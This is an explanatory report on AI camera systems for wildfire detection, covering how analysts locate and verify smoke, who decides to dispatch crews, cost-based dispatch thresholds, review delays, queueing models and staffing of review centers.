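An analyst helps most by marking the base of the plume, where the smoke left the ground or the treetops. This often means going back to the first frames, before the wind had spread the smoke. Govil, Welch and colleagues (2020), in *Preliminary Results from a Wildfire Detection System Using Deep Learning*, found that their system worked best when the base was visible. If a ridge hides the base, the analyst can still use the bearing but should treat the distance as unknown.

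The operator then checks whether the mapped location matches the picture. If the software puts the fire beyond a lake but the smoke is clearly rising in front of the lake, the location is wrong. Matthews and colleagues thought that operators with local knowledge could have caught many of the trial's gross errors this way. EYEfi users could also check in the other direction by clicking a spot on the map to turn the camera toward it.

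Before crossing two bearings, an analyst needs to know that both cameras show the same plume. The smoke should start at about the same time in both views, and a sudden puff or change of color should appear in both. Its apparent width should also fit its distance from each camera, since a plume looks half as wide from twice the distance. Wind can complicate the comparison, because a plume that leans left in one view will lean right when seen from the opposite side.

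Simultaneous fires can make camera bearings cross where there is no fire. If two cameras each show the same two plumes, the four bearings can cross at four points, only two of which mark fires. Three plumes can produce nine crossings, six of them false. A third camera eliminates most false crossings because its bearings are unlikely to pass through them. Without a third camera, the analyst has to match the plumes by their timing and appearance, or rule out crossings that fall on water or behind a hill.

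Individual fires are hard to locate when many are burning close together. When crews burned logging debris during the Australian trial, camera operators weren't sure how to report so many plumes in such a small area. The tower observer, who knew the forest well, distinguished most of the burns, but some of the forest block numbers in the observer's reports didn't match the agency's records.

Merging duplicate flags uses the same geometry. Govil's website found recent notifications whose wedges intersected, shaded the wedges on one map and highlighted the overlap. But 40-mile wedges from different fires can also intersect. An analyst who merges two fires by mistake may hide the second in the first one's record, so it is safer to merge flags only when their location, timing and appearance all agree.

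Duplicates from one camera are easier to suppress. Govil and colleagues, who ran the 2019 field test mentioned earlier, silenced a camera's notifications until it had gone an hour without detecting smoke. If a fire was wrongly dismissed and kept smoking, that camera could therefore send no further notifications about it for much longer than an hour. Another camera could still flag the fire, which is a good reason not to silence every camera in an area.

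### A second view as evidence

A second camera also helps confirm that the smoke is real. Glare, a dirty lens or an insect can look like smoke on one camera, but is very unlikely to produce a matching shape on the right bearing from a camera on another mountain.

In the imaginary network described earlier, the software produced ten correct flags and 720 false ones a day. Suppose a second camera covers every location, and its software also flags 80% of the real fires and, by coincidence, 1% of the false flags. Both cameras would then agree on eight fires and about seven false flags. About 53% of the flags they agree on would be real fires, compared with 1.4% of all the flags.

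A center that rejected flags with only one view would miss the other two fires. Govil and colleagues saw cases in which haze, distance or terrain kept some of the cameras pointing toward a fire from capturing a detectable image of its smoke. It makes more sense to review flags with two views first, then the rest. An analyst also can't tell from a second view whether real smoke is harmless.

### What a wrong location costs

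How much a location error matters depends heavily on the roads. A crew sent 200 m off course in open grassland will probably see the smoke on arrival, but in canyon country the same error could put them on the wrong side of a gorge. At 30 km/h, a 5 km error adds ten minutes of driving if a road connects the two places. Matthews and colleagues estimated that, in dry summer conditions, a fire could grow by up to 0.15 hectares (0.4 acres) in ten minutes even on a day of low to moderate fire danger. On a dangerous day it could grow much faster.

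Small location errors can also matter to a utility. In the Pano pilot, seeing how close a fire was to electrical equipment helped analysts decide whether to investigate further or take action such as cutting power to a line. A typical error of 580 m can put the estimated location on the wrong side of that line or in another fire agency's territory.

Locating a fire also takes time. CAL FIRE's database lists the 2018 Holy Fire in Southern California as starting three minutes after the first 911 call. Govil and colleagues attribute the gap to verifying, locating and recording the fire, and argue that a camera image with a known direction could have saved some or all of that time. CAL FIRE captain Brent Pascua told Wildfire Today that staff check 911 reports on screen and use several cameras to pinpoint the smoke.

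An analyst with only one bearing can send the alert without waiting for a second camera. The alert can give the direction and a range of likely distances, which a crew can use more safely than an exact coordinate that puts the fire on the wrong ridge. Trained personnel and firefighters may still have to determine exactly where the fire is, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025).

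## Who decides to send fire engines, and on what evidence

Often one organization confirms a fire and another has the power to send engines. Rogers writes in *Over 1,000 AI cameras help spot Calif. wildfires before the first 911* that California's cameras can't dispatch anything on their own.

### What each desk may decide

A vendor's analyst can confirm a flag, dismiss it or keep watching, but cannot send fire engines. Once Pano AI's analysts confirm a fire, the customer's staff and first responders get a text message or an email, according to *AI-powered wildfire detection and intelligence for safer, faster decision-making*, a page by the reseller Carahsoft. For a dispatcher, this alert is much like a 911 call from someone with unusually good equipment, and the dispatcher still decides what to send, if anything.

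The vendor has more say over the flags it dismisses, because they never become alerts. In practice, an analyst who dismisses a flag decides that no engine will go, at least until the software flags the smoke again or somebody calls to report it.

Duty officers and dispatch staff review the flags at CAL FIRE's ECCs, and the officer who decides that the camera shows a fire also dispatches the crews, according to Government Technology's *AI Cameras Spot Wildfire in Rural San Luis Obispo County*. The chief on duty may be asleep at home when an alert arrives. The Los Angeles Times' *As California fires worsen, can AI come to the rescue?* describes how a text message woke battalion chief Scott Slumpff just before 3 a.m. one night in 2023. The message said that an anomaly "has been confirmed in your area of interest", which suggests that someone had already reviewed the flag. Crews set out within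 minutes and stopped the fire on Mount Laguna at 10 feet by 10 feet (3 m by 3 m).

After a flag is confirmed, a person still has to take the information from the cameras and enter it into the dispatch system, CAL FIRE's Chris Africa said in USC Story Space's *Artificial intelligence newest measure in California wildfire detection*.

Staff can add engines or aircraft if the cameras show a fire growing quickly while crews are driving to it, CAL FIRE's Ryan Grebe told Government Technology. The drive can be long, as it was in 2024 when the software detected a fire on La Panza Ranch in San Luis Obispo County, about 40 minutes from the nearest CAL FIRE station. No one called 911 about that fire. Crews put it out, and it was later mapped at 16 acres (6.5 hectares). In Santa Barbara County, the fire department can launch aircraft before the first engine arrives if two or more cameras have located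 the fire, Captain Scott Safechuck told the Santa Barbara Independent.

Other fire agencies on the California network respond to the software's alerts with their own crews. The software alone first alerted the Orange County Fire Authority to a vegetation fire in Black Star Canyon at around 2 a.m. on December 4, 2024. The agency's firefighters kept the fire to under one acre, Government Technology reported.

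A utility's watch desk can notify the fire authorities, but its own decisions concern its crews and equipment. The most drastic is to cut power to whole areas in dangerous weather. For this, PG&E relies heavily on its Fire Potential Index, a forecast that combines weather, fuel moisture, terrain and vegetation to estimate the chance that a fire would become large, for each hour and each cell 0.7 km across. PG&E also uses the index to help decide when to use settings that shut off a line quickly if something touches it. It may therefore cut power where no camera shows smoke. Fire agencies may also send engines to smoke that threatens no power line.

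### The fire near Auburn

At 2:33 a.m. on July 6, 2025, the software flagged a possible fire near Auburn, in the foothills east of Sacramento. Nobody had called 911. Staff at CAL FIRE's Grass Valley ECC verified the flag and sent engines. The crews put the fire out before it spread beyond a 30-by-30-foot (9-by-9 m) area.

Brian York, CAL FIRE's deputy chief for fire intelligence, called this "a perfect example" of a fire that gets no attention because crews put it out while it is small. The case is good evidence that a center will send engines in the middle of the night without a human witness. It is weaker evidence about speed, because Rogers gives no times for the confirmation, the dispatch or the crews' arrival. Nobody knows what the fire would have done by morning without a response. It might have gone out by itself, since night air is usually cooler and damper, or it might have reached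 dry brush while everyone nearby was asleep. CAL FIRE also chose the example, and a false alarm that sent an engine to a patch of fog would probably not have made the news.

### Brandenburg's forest fire centers

In Brandenburg, the German state that surrounds Berlin, foresters review the detections and a separate service handles dispatch. The state's two forest fire centers, in Eberswalde and Wünsdorf, use FireWatch, a later version of the system in the Australian trial. A January 2024 decree in the state's official gazette (Land Brandenburg, *Amtsblatt für Brandenburg*, 2024) sets out this division of duties.

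The forest fire centers evaluate smoke that the sensors detect or that people report. When a center confirms a forest fire, it must immediately notify the duty officer of the local forest office and the regional control center, which dispatches fire crews and ambulances. The state has five of these control centers, according to its environment ministry, MLEUV Brandenburg. At the fire, the local fire service's incident commander takes charge, and a forester acts as adviser. The decree also requires a control center that receives a report of a forest fire to tell the forest fire center at once.

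The forest fire centers must have staff on duty only when the fire danger level is 3 or higher on a five-level scale. On lower-danger days, the state presumably depends more on people who see smoke and call.

According to a case study of FireWatch that Land Brandenburg published in 2024, a shift leader and five operators, most of them forestry workers, are on duty when the danger is high enough across a verification center's whole territory. During a day shift they assess 200 to 400 flags and report only the suspected fires to the control centers. The software chooses the responsible control center from the estimated location, so an operator can't notify the wrong one, although a bad estimate near a boundary could still send the report to the wrong center.

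The two documents differ on how much evidence an operator needs before reporting a fire. The decree requires notice once the center has established that there is a fire, while the case study describes operators notifying the control center as soon as they suspect one. Waiting to establish that there is a fire would reduce false alerts but delay some true ones.

In 2025, the state connected the two services' computers. Suspected fires now go straight into the control centers' dispatch software, and the forest fire centers can see which forest fires the control centers have sent crews to, according to the interior ministry's report on the season, *Waldbrandbericht Brandenburg 2025* (MIK Brandenburg, 2026). The ministry doesn't explain whether an operator must release each suspected fire first, but the decree still makes the forest fire centers responsible for evaluating them.

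Mendes, Negro and colleagues (2025), in *Wildfire Peer Review report*, praised the state's early detection after an EU-funded review. They recommended updating the decree to clarify roles and responsibilities, and suggested more flexibility between the forest and civil protection authorities. Their advice covers wildfire management as a whole, so it isn't evidence that this handoff has failed.

The season report does include one delayed alarm. On July 1, 2025, reports of smoke on a heath near Babben began at about noon, but the fire services didn't get the alarm until 12:28 p.m. It was 33 °C, with gusts of up to 30 km/h. The fire burned 13 to 15 hectares (32 to 37 acres), and about 120 people had to leave the village of Kleinbahren. MIK Brandenburg doesn't say who reported the smoke or what happened in that half hour. The delay could have come from the handoff between the services, vague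 reports or something else.

### How likely a fire has to be

Whoever orders the dispatch is rarely certain, so it helps to work out how much evidence is enough. Let *p* be the probability that a flag shows an unplanned fire that needs crews. *F* is the expected loss from a needless dispatch, including fuel, crew time, the risk of a crash and the engine's absence from its own area. *L* is the expected extra loss from withholding a dispatch when the fire is real. *L* is less than the fire's total damage, because crews can't prevent all of it and somebody else will usually report the fire later.

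Withholding a dispatch costs *p* × *L* on average, and ordering one costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. Dispatching is therefore the cheaper choice when:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

If *L* is 19 times *F*, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. Suppose there are 100 flags, each with a 5% chance of being a fire. Sending engines to all of them means 95 wasted trips, at a cost of 95*F*. Ignoring all of them means five neglected fires at 19*F* each, which is also 95*F*. If the chance is any higher, sending engines costs less than ignoring the flags.

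An agency can therefore be right to send engines to smoke that is probably not a wildfire. Most unreviewed flags are still too unlikely to be real to justify sending engines. In the imaginary network of 1,000 cameras, 1.4% of the flags were real before review and 58% of the alerts were real after it, so review raises the typical probability from well below the threshold to far above it. In CAL FIRE's early count, 77 of 128 incidents proved to be fires, so sending engines to every incident would have been worthwhile on average if *L* was at least two-thirds of *F*.

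The formula assumes that engines are sent now or never, but a dispatcher can also send them before the review and cancel them if it finds fog. Suppose the loss from a canceled trip is a tenth of *F*, and the loss from a two-minute review delay equals *F* when the fire is real. Sending engines before the review is then better when *p* is above about 9%. A thick column of smoke is well above that threshold, though a typical unreviewed flag is below it. This may be why CAL FIRE sometimes begins sending resources as soon as a detection comes in.

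*L* is the hardest number to estimate. Grebe thought the La Panza fire could have grown to a few hundred acres in another half hour to an hour, and Slumpff made a similar guess about Mount Laguna. Both were praising a new system, and nobody can test their guesses. *L* depends heavily on how soon someone else would call. Rogers notes that in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, residents with cell phones reported fires almost as soon as they began, so ignoring a flag there might have delayed dispatch by only a minute or two, while on a remote ranch the delay could be hours.

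### Weather, scarce crews and patrols

The table applies the formula to different days. The costs are invented, with a needless dispatch on an ordinary summer day counting as 1.

| Conditions | *F* | *L* | Dispatch above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summer day | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Cool, damp day | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Hot, dry, windy day | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Ordinary day, few crews free | 3 | 19 | 14% |
| Hot, dry, windy day, few crews free | 10 | 99 | 9% |

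Dangerous weather raises *L* because a few minutes' delay can let a fire escape. A flag with a 3% chance of being real would justify sending an engine on the windy day but not on the ordinary one. But wind also raises dust, so the same weather that lowers the threshold may make the typical flag less likely to be a fire.

*F* rises when crews are scarce, because an engine sent to check on a cloud can't respond to another fire that starts in the meantime. In 2023, the center that allocates crews and aircraft across the United States couldn't fill nearly three in ten of the requests it received, according to FireRescue1. That figure covers requests to a national hub rather than first responses to new smoke, but the same days tend to strain both. On the day of the Babben fire, as many as twelve fires burned at once in Brandenburg. When bad weather and a shortage coincide, as in the last row,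 the threshold may be higher than on an ordinary day, even though each neglected fire would do more harm.

Dispatchers can often send just one engine or a patrol to check a report. Jamie Barnes, Utah's state forester, said in WNYC's *How AI is helping fight wildfires* that a call may reach dispatch as a "smoke check" or as a known fire. YubaNet (2025), a news site that logs incidents around Grass Valley, recorded two ordinary calls on September 28. In the afternoon, units went on a smoke check after someone reported a campfire. Earlier that day, units had set out for a reported house fire at 11:09 a.m. The first crew arrived five minutes later and saw nothing from outside, and at 11:18 the officer in charge reported burnt food and canceled the other units.

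Suppose a patrol to a false flag costs 0.2*F*, and sending a patrol to a real fire reduces the extra loss from 19*F* to 4*F*. It doesn't reduce the loss to zero, because the full response starts later. The average costs, in units of *F*, are:

- wait: 19*p*
- patrol: 0.2(1 − *p*) + 4*p*
- full dispatch: 1 − *p*

A patrol is the cheapest choice when *p* is between about 1.3% and 17%, and a full dispatch is cheapest above that. With the patrol option, some flags that would have got no response under the 5% rule get a visit, and doubtful ones that would have got several engines get only one.

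With these numbers, even the average unreviewed flag, at 1.4%, narrowly qualifies for a patrol. But the imaginary network produces 730 flags a day, and no agency has that many patrols. The formula does not account for other flags that need the same crews, so a center with a long list has to raise *F* until it orders no more visits than its crews can make.

If the nearest patrol is 40 minutes away, as at La Panza, sending it might reduce the extra loss only from 19*F* to 15*F*. The patrol would then be the best choice only when *p* is between 4.8% and 5.1%, a range too narrow to be useful in practice. In remote country it is better to send the full response early and keep a camera on the smoke, because the drive is long enough to turn the crews around if the alarm proves false.

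### When the vendor and the agency disagree

The fire agency has the final say on dispatch, so a dispatcher who doubts a fire can overrule the vendor that confirmed it. It is less clear how far the dispatcher should trust a second look. Suppose 90 of every 100 alerts are real, roughly what the Pano pilot found in 2021. Suppose also that a dispatcher who opens the same footage misses the smoke in 30% of the real cases and correctly sees none in 90% of the false ones. The dispatcher would then see no smoke in 27 real fires and nine false alarms. Three-quarters of the alerts the dispatcher doubts would therefore be real fires, a share far above any threshold in the table.

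Local knowledge is a better reason to overrule the vendor. For example, the dispatcher might find a planned burn registered for the same place and hour. If such a record exists for nine of the ten false alarms but only one in 100 of the real fires, the chance of a wildfire drops to about 9%. Calling the landowner or sending a patrol then makes more sense than sending a full response or doing nothing.

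The vendor may also be judging whether there is smoke while the agency judges whether it needs an engine, so an analyst can be right to report smoke on a hillside and the dispatcher right not to send one. If the agency replies "known burn" instead of not responding, the analyst learns that the smoke was real but needed no engine. If the agency checks every alert itself, the vendor can also pass on doubtful flags, provided it labels them as doubtful, because a false one takes up a dispatcher's attention but doesn't send out an engine.

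Public records of such disagreements are hard to find. Brandenburg's decree has no procedure for when a control center doubts a fire that foresters have reported. In PG&E's territory, the software notifies CAL FIRE and the utility at the same time, so each can act without the other's agreement. CAL FIRE can send engines while the utility leaves its lines on, or the reverse. The danger is that a PG&E analyst who sees a fire may assume CAL FIRE has seen it too, when a short phone call would confirm whether it has.

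### When a flag and an emergency call arrive together

LAist reports that a large column of smoke near a city often brings several 911 calls, and that cameras can help confirm the details. A caller may know what is burning and whether anyone is in danger but be vague about the location. A camera provides a bearing to the smoke, which helps locate the fire, but can't show who owns the property.

A flag and a matching call together are much stronger evidence than a flag alone. In the imaginary network, with ten real flags and 720 false ones a day, suppose callers report four of the ten fires within five minutes, and 0.2% of the false flags happen to coincide with a call about smoke in the same area. There would be four real matches and about 1.4 false ones a day. About 74% of the flags with a matching call would then be fires, so the dispatcher has no reason to hold the engines until the camera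 review is finished.

This calculation assumes that the false flags and the mistaken calls are unrelated. Fog after a thunderstorm can cause both a false flag from the software and a mistaken call from a driver on the highway, and two reports of the same fog are not much better evidence than one. The dispatcher also has to make sure that the call and the flag are about the same smoke. If there are two fires a few kilometers apart and the center files both reports under one incident, the second fire may get no engine.

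Camera images sometimes cast doubt on a caller's report. Someone in Santa Barbara County reported what looked like a boat on fire off the coast near Campus Point. The fire department checked its cameras and saw only a thick layer of sea fog, which the software had not flagged, Safechuck told the Santa Barbara Independent. This kind of check works unusually well over open water because nothing blocks the view. If a caller reports smoke in a canyon that no camera can see into, the absence of smoke in the images is no reason to hold back engines.

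Pano AI combines its own detections with data from emergency services, so its analysts may learn of an emergency call before they finish reviewing a possible fire flagged by the AI. Sending the alert is still useful because the location and video can help crews already on the way.

### When nobody acts on an alert

An alert can fail even after the software and the analysts have correctly identified a fire. The person who receives the text message may be asleep, off duty or busy with another fire, or the email may sit unread in a shared inbox. In the earlier example of a season with 200 visible fires, the software flagged 180 and analysts accepted 171. If nobody at the agency opens 3% of those alerts in time, the system misses about five more fires, compared with the nine that analysts wrongly dismissed.

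Sending an alert to several organizations at once, as Pano does, makes it more likely that somebody reads it, but also makes it easier for each recipient to assume that another has responded. It is safer to name one desk that must acknowledge the alert within a fixed time, such as two minutes, and to have the analyst call if it doesn't. If nobody answers, the analyst needs a second number, ideally for a dispatch center with someone awake all night.

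An acknowledgment proves only that someone has seen the alert. Brandenburg's computer link also lets the forest fire centers see which forest fires have had crews sent to them. An operator who has reported a fire and sees no dispatch after a few minutes can call and ask why. There may be a good reason, such as a crew already being there under another incident number.

No well-documented case of a fire agency ignoring a vendor's confirmed alert is publicly known. That is only mildly reassuring, since neither the vendor nor the agency would have much reason to publicize one, and both could face serious legal consequences. An agency that receives an alert and decides not to send anyone should at least record the decision and the reason, and keep a camera on the smoke. Without that record, a later reviewer can't tell whether the agency decided against sending anyone or never read the alert.

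## How long review takes and how many people it needs

The time between the first visible smoke and an alert includes turning the camera, processing the image, locating the smoke and sending the alert, as well as the two-minute review delay in the dispatch calculation.

The camera's rotation speed limits how quickly an analyst can confirm smoke. In the 2021 Pano pilot, each camera took a minute to turn full circle. EPRI reasoned that in the fastest confirmed detection, the software would detect smoke one minute after an image that showed none, and an analyst would confirm it on the next rotation, two minutes after the clear image. Because the smoke could have appeared at any point in the first minute, it would have been visible for 90 seconds on average by the time it was confirmed. With ALERTCalifornia's two-minute rotation, the average would be three minutes.

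The table adds the other steps. The rotation times are real, but the rest are assumptions for a center with two analysts and software that flags the smoke in the first image showing it.

| Step | One-minute rotation | Two-minute rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Camera comes round to the smoke | 30 s | 60 s |
| Software receives and processes the image | 10 s | 10 s |
| Flag waits in the queue | 7 s | 7 s |
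| Analyst studies the flag | 45 s | 45 s |
| Analyst waits for the next image | 8 s | 68 s |
| Analyst locates the smoke | 30 s | 30 s |
| Alert goes out | 20 s | 20 s |
| Total | 2 min 30 s | 4 min |

Review time is one minute in the first column and two in the second. After studying the flag, the analyst waits only eight seconds for the next image with the faster camera, but more than a minute with the slower one.

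Detection took longer than this for many of the pilot's test fires. With its final model, from November 2021, Pano's system detected 60% of them within four minutes of the first visible smoke and 85% within ten. It detected the rest later or not at all. EPRI doesn't give the number of test fires. It also doesn't say whether the times include an analyst's confirmation, so the delays can't be divided between software and people. The software probably caused most of the longest delays, because an analyst who waits for one more image adds only a minute, but an analyst who wrongly dismissed a detection could also have caused a ten-minute delay.

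Newer information on review times is vague. Climate Central reports that Pano's analysts alert fire agencies "often within minutes". In August 2026, the company advertised for staff in the United States to give its center's alerts a second review on behalf of utilities. Pano AI's *Incident Analysis and Community Engagement Associate* (2026) sets a target of under five minutes for assessing an incident and alerting the customer. This target applies to the second review, so it doesn't show how long the first one takes. No operator appears to have published its analysts' review times, including how long the slowest tenth of reviews take.

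Even with a few extra minutes of review, the cameras may still alert the utility well before people call 911. Cindy Kobold, a meteorologist at APS, told Pineda and Peterson that the cameras notify the utility about 45 minutes before the first 911 call on average. An extra two minutes of review would use less than 5% of that lead, though a few fires in sparsely populated areas could account for much of the average.

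### The one-minute standard for emergency calls

The US time standard for emergency calls offers a rough comparison. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) recommends that dispatch centers process 90% of the most urgent calls within 60 seconds. The recommendation was part of NFPA 1221, which the association has since merged into NFPA 1225.

Many centers miss the target. NFPA Journal (2023) reported on a study of 1.2 million call records. Centers that followed a standard such as NFPA 1225 took 1 minute 18 seconds on average and processed 65% of calls in under a minute, while centers that followed no standard averaged nearly seven minutes. Centers that adopt a standard may also have more staff and better equipment, so the difference doesn't prove that adopting one speeds up a center.

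The 60-second figure also has little research behind it. Thompson, Galasso and Clawson argue in *The misfired magic bullet of 1-minute dispatch* that it rests on consensus without supporting statistics, and that hurried dispatchers send too many engines or too few. They have an interest in the question because Clawson runs Priority Dispatch, whose business is structured call-taking. But NFPA Journal also found no scientific evidence that the specific time limits are vital, and the NFPA 1225 committee planned to reconsider them. A 2027 edition of the standard has since reached its final second-draft ballot, according to HFM Magazine's *NFPA weekly update*, so the limit may change.

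*911 CALL-PROCESSING WORKSHOP*, a presentation by the Californian fire dispatch agency CONFIRE, attributes a limit of 64 seconds to another standard, NFPA 1710, with 90 seconds for calls that need translation or medical questions.

A closer comparison for a vendor's center is a private station that monitors burglar and fire alarms. Under NFPA 72, the fire alarm code, such a station must pass a fire signal to the public dispatch center "immediately". Under a nonbinding note in the code's annex, routine handling should take no more than 90 seconds, according to Security Sales & Integration's *This Small Change in NFPA 72 Could Prove Costly for Alarm Dealers*. Unlike people who review AI smoke detections, alarm station staff don't usually have to decide whether a pale smudge in an image is smoke or cloud.

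None of these limits covers camera flags. Review at a vendor's center also happens before the dispatch center starts its clock. If the vendor takes two minutes and the dispatcher then takes the 78-second average, the crew gets its orders more than three minutes after the flag appeared, but the dispatch center records only 78 seconds.

Staff at some of the 911 centers in the study told researchers that they could be accurate or efficient, but not both. Chuck Berdan, a former director of a large California center, disagreed. He told NFPA Journal that a dispatcher needs only the location, a phone number and what is wrong. An analyst who sees a thick column of smoke from two cameras already knows the location and what is wrong, and has little reason to keep looking. It is harder to decide when to stop if the smoke is faint, because another minute of watching may change the analyst's conclusion.

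### What another image is worth

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a flag shows a fire at 20%, and that in the next image the plume is still rising from the same spot in 90% of real fires and 10% of false flags. The chance of a fire then rises to 69% if the plume is still there and falls to less than 3% if it is gone.

A third image with the plume still there would raise the chance to 95%, but only if it were independent evidence. Fog that has sat on a ridge for two images will probably still be there in the third. Waiting helps most when a fire and a false alarm would look different by the next image. Dust from a truck, for example, thins out, while a fire keeps producing smoke.

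The fire keeps growing during review. If it spreads outward at a steady speed and crews would otherwise arrive 25 minutes after it started, a one-minute delay would make its area about 8% larger when they arrived, and a two-minute delay about 17% larger. That may be acceptable in exchange for a confirmed detection, but strong wind could make the fire grow much more during the delay.

An analyst can look at an earlier image without waiting, since the camera has already taken it. Having an earlier image helped the AI models that Zhao and colleagues tested find more smoke, and none wrongly reported smoke in more than 6% of clear images. People may behave differently, but it makes sense for an analyst to check an earlier image before deciding to wait.

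Developers can also make the software wait until a detection persists over several consecutive frames before confirming it. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a fire module that works this way and reports that separating confirmed events from alarms sharply reduces false positives on continuous video. Several frames of ordinary video may pass in less than a second, but three consecutive images from a camera that returns to the same view every two minutes span four minutes.

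Requiring two detections in a row delays alerts for faint smoke the most. Suppose the software recognizes a plume in 80% of the images that show it. It needs 1.25 images on average to detect the plume once, and about 2.8 to detect it twice in a row. With a two-minute rotation, waiting for the second detection adds about three minutes. If the software recognizes a fainter plume in only 40% of images, the same rule adds more than 12 minutes.

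These figures assume that the software has the same independent chance of flagging smoke in each image. A growing plume gets easier to recognize, so the real delay would often be shorter. An analyst who waits can also confirm smoke in the second image even if the software doesn't flag it again, which the rule doesn't allow.

### Filling a seat around the clock

Staffing one seat at all hours takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for absences. A person paid for 2,080 hours a year might spend 160 on leave and holidays, 40 off sick and 80 in training, leaving 1,800 at the desk. A year has 8,760 hours, so one seat takes about 4.9 people, and slightly more if shifts overlap so that one analyst can tell the next about smoke that needs watching.

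A center with one seat also has no one reviewing detections when the analyst takes a break. NFPA 1221 requires at least two people on duty at all times in a dispatch center, according to Firehouse's *Fire Dispatch*. A vendor's center isn't a dispatch center and may not have to comply, but two seats is a sensible minimum for anyone who promises continuous review. Staffing two seats around the clock takes nearly ten people, even if the network has only a few dozen cameras.

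Demand also changes with the season. A team large enough for August will have little to do in a wet February, and people hired in July have to learn the work when it is busiest. In August 2026, Pano AI advertised for an analyst to forecast staffing from past incident numbers, the season and how much work its reviewers complete, and to plan cover for peak wildfire season (*Operations Analyst*, 2026).

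### How long flags wait in a queue

If 60 flags arrive per hour and an analyst takes 45 seconds on average to review one, a single analyst would be busy for 45 minutes of each hour. Some flags would still have to wait, because they arrive at irregular intervals and can come in during another review.

The standard model for this is called M/M/c, where *c* is the number of people serving the queue. It assumes that flags arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. If *S* is the average review and *ρ* is the share of the time that analysts are busy, the average waits are:

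- one analyst: *S* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)
- two analysts: *S* × *ρ*² / (1 − *ρ*²)

Adding a second analyst lowers *ρ* from 0.75 to 0.375 and cuts the average wait from 135 seconds to about 7 seconds, because a flag then has to wait only when both analysts are busy.

Some flags would wait far longer than the average. With one analyst, about 14% would wait more than five minutes before anyone opened them. With two analysts, about 4% would wait more than one minute.

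| Flags per hour | One analyst | Two analysts | Three analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 27 s | 2 s | under 1 s |
| 60 | 135 s | 7 s | 1 s |
| 120 | queue keeps growing | 58 s | 7 s |
| 180 | queue keeps growing | queue keeps growing | 34 s |

The imaginary network of 1,000 cameras produces 730 flags a day, or about 30 an hour. Reviewing them at 45 seconds each would take about nine hours of analyst time a day. If the flags arrived evenly through the day and night, one analyst could handle them with an average wait of about half a minute.

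The table also shows the advantage of sharing staff. Two separate centers, each with one analyst and 60 flags an hour, would have an average wait of 135 seconds. If they merged, two analysts would share 120 flags an hour and the average wait would drop to 58 seconds. This favors a vendor that serves many customers from one pool of analysts, although an analyst who covers several states is less likely to know that a particular white plume comes from a geothermal vent.

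More analysts would reduce waiting, but in this model 26% of reviews would still last more than a minute even if no flag waited. For 90% of reviews to finish within 60 seconds, as the call-processing standard requires for urgent calls, the average review would have to take about 26 seconds or less. That might be enough time to dismiss an obvious cloud, but it leaves little time to check a second camera.

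Emergency call centers already plan their staffing this way. The LAPD (2026) told the Los Angeles city government that it had used an Erlang calculator, a tool for such queueing calculations. With an average of 332 emergency calls an hour, the department calculated that it needed 100 operators over 24 hours to answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds.

Brandenburg's forest fire centers have more staff than the model implies they need. Even with 400 flags in an eight-hour shift, five operators spending 45 seconds on each would be busy only about an eighth of the time. They may spend much longer on each flag, or the state may staff for its worst hours, which would be wise.

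### Foggy mornings and fire outbreaks

Flags often share a cause, such as a bank of fog that covers many cameras. If 12 cameras each flagged the fog on every two-minute rotation, they would produce 360 flags an hour, twice the highest rate in the table. Software that merges repeated flags would reduce this number, but it could hide a real fire in the fog.

A much smaller burst can still overwhelm a center. Suppose two analysts usually receive 60 flags an hour, but fog raises this to 180 for two hours. Together they can review 160 an hour, so about 40 flags are waiting when the fog lifts, and the last one waits about 15 minutes. The center averages only 70 flags an hour over the whole day, so a manager who put that average into the model would expect a wait of 11 seconds.

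One analyst can review 80 flags an hour, so 200 would be waiting by the end of the fog. With 60 new flags still arriving each hour, clearing the backlog would take another ten hours. With three analysts, flags would wait an average of about 34 seconds during the same fog.

Fire outbreaks cause a different problem, because real fires take longer to handle. The analyst has to locate the smoke, send an alert and perhaps answer a call from the fire agency. Suppose 6 of the 60 flags in an hour are fires that take five minutes each, while the other 54 still take 45 seconds each. That is about 70 minutes of work, more than one analyst can do in an hour, even though the number of flags hasn't changed. Lightning can start many fires within hours, and several cameras may flag each fire.

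When many flags arrive at once, opening the highest-scoring ones first helps, but it can leave the faintest smoke until last. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) tested two small models at settings meant to catch 95% of all positive images. Both detected at least 99% of images with flames and smoke, but only about 92% and 91% of those with smoke alone. A young fire on a distant hillside often shows no flames, so a center that sorts by score should limit how long any flag can wait for review.

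Analysts are also tempted to hurry when queues are long. The model uses an average review time of 45 seconds, even at the end of a foggy shift. If analysts speed up, the queue will be shorter, but some of the time saved may come from skipped checks.

### Who reviews the flags

Pano uses contractors abroad. In 2025, it advertised for a director to lead its Intelligence Centers. One version of the advertisement, Pano AI's *Director of Customer Service*, requires experience with "3rd-party Asian based partners", which suggests overseas contractors but doesn't prove that they review flags. In another version, Pano AI's *Director of Call Center*, the director would manage "3rd party vendors for our Pano Intelligence Centers in India and the Philippines". A year later, Pano wrote in an advertisement for an operations analyst that it was adding more "review vendors" and wanted the analyst to visit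 vendor sites abroad.

None of this shows how many analysts work abroad or whether all first reviews happen there. The 2025 advertisements for a manager required at least seven years in customer service leadership but didn't mention fire experience. The company may have different requirements for the people who look at the images.

Flatworld Solutions, an outsourcing company with offices in India and the Philippines, gives a rare staffing figure. In an undated case study, it describes supplying 104 full-time staff to an unnamed "global leader in early wildfire detection" for round-the-clock service in the United States and Australia. The staff check AI detections against camera footage, pass on confirmed fires, answer incoming calls and watch live feeds for smoke that the software missed.

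The client might be Pano, which works in both countries and has the same kinds of customers, but that is a guess. At 4.9 people per seat, 104 people would keep about 21 seats filled around the clock. The case study mentions structured training in classifying detections and written procedures for escalating those that show smoke, but it doesn't say how long the training lasts, whether the staff have fought fires or how well they perform.

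Offices in Asia can make American nights easier to staff. Midnight in California in summer is 12:30 p.m. in India and 3 p.m. in the Philippines, so analysts there can review night images during their working day. Late afternoon in California, often a dangerous time for wildfires, is less convenient. At 4 p.m. in California, it is 7 a.m. in the Philippines and 4:30 a.m. in India, near the end of a night shift there.

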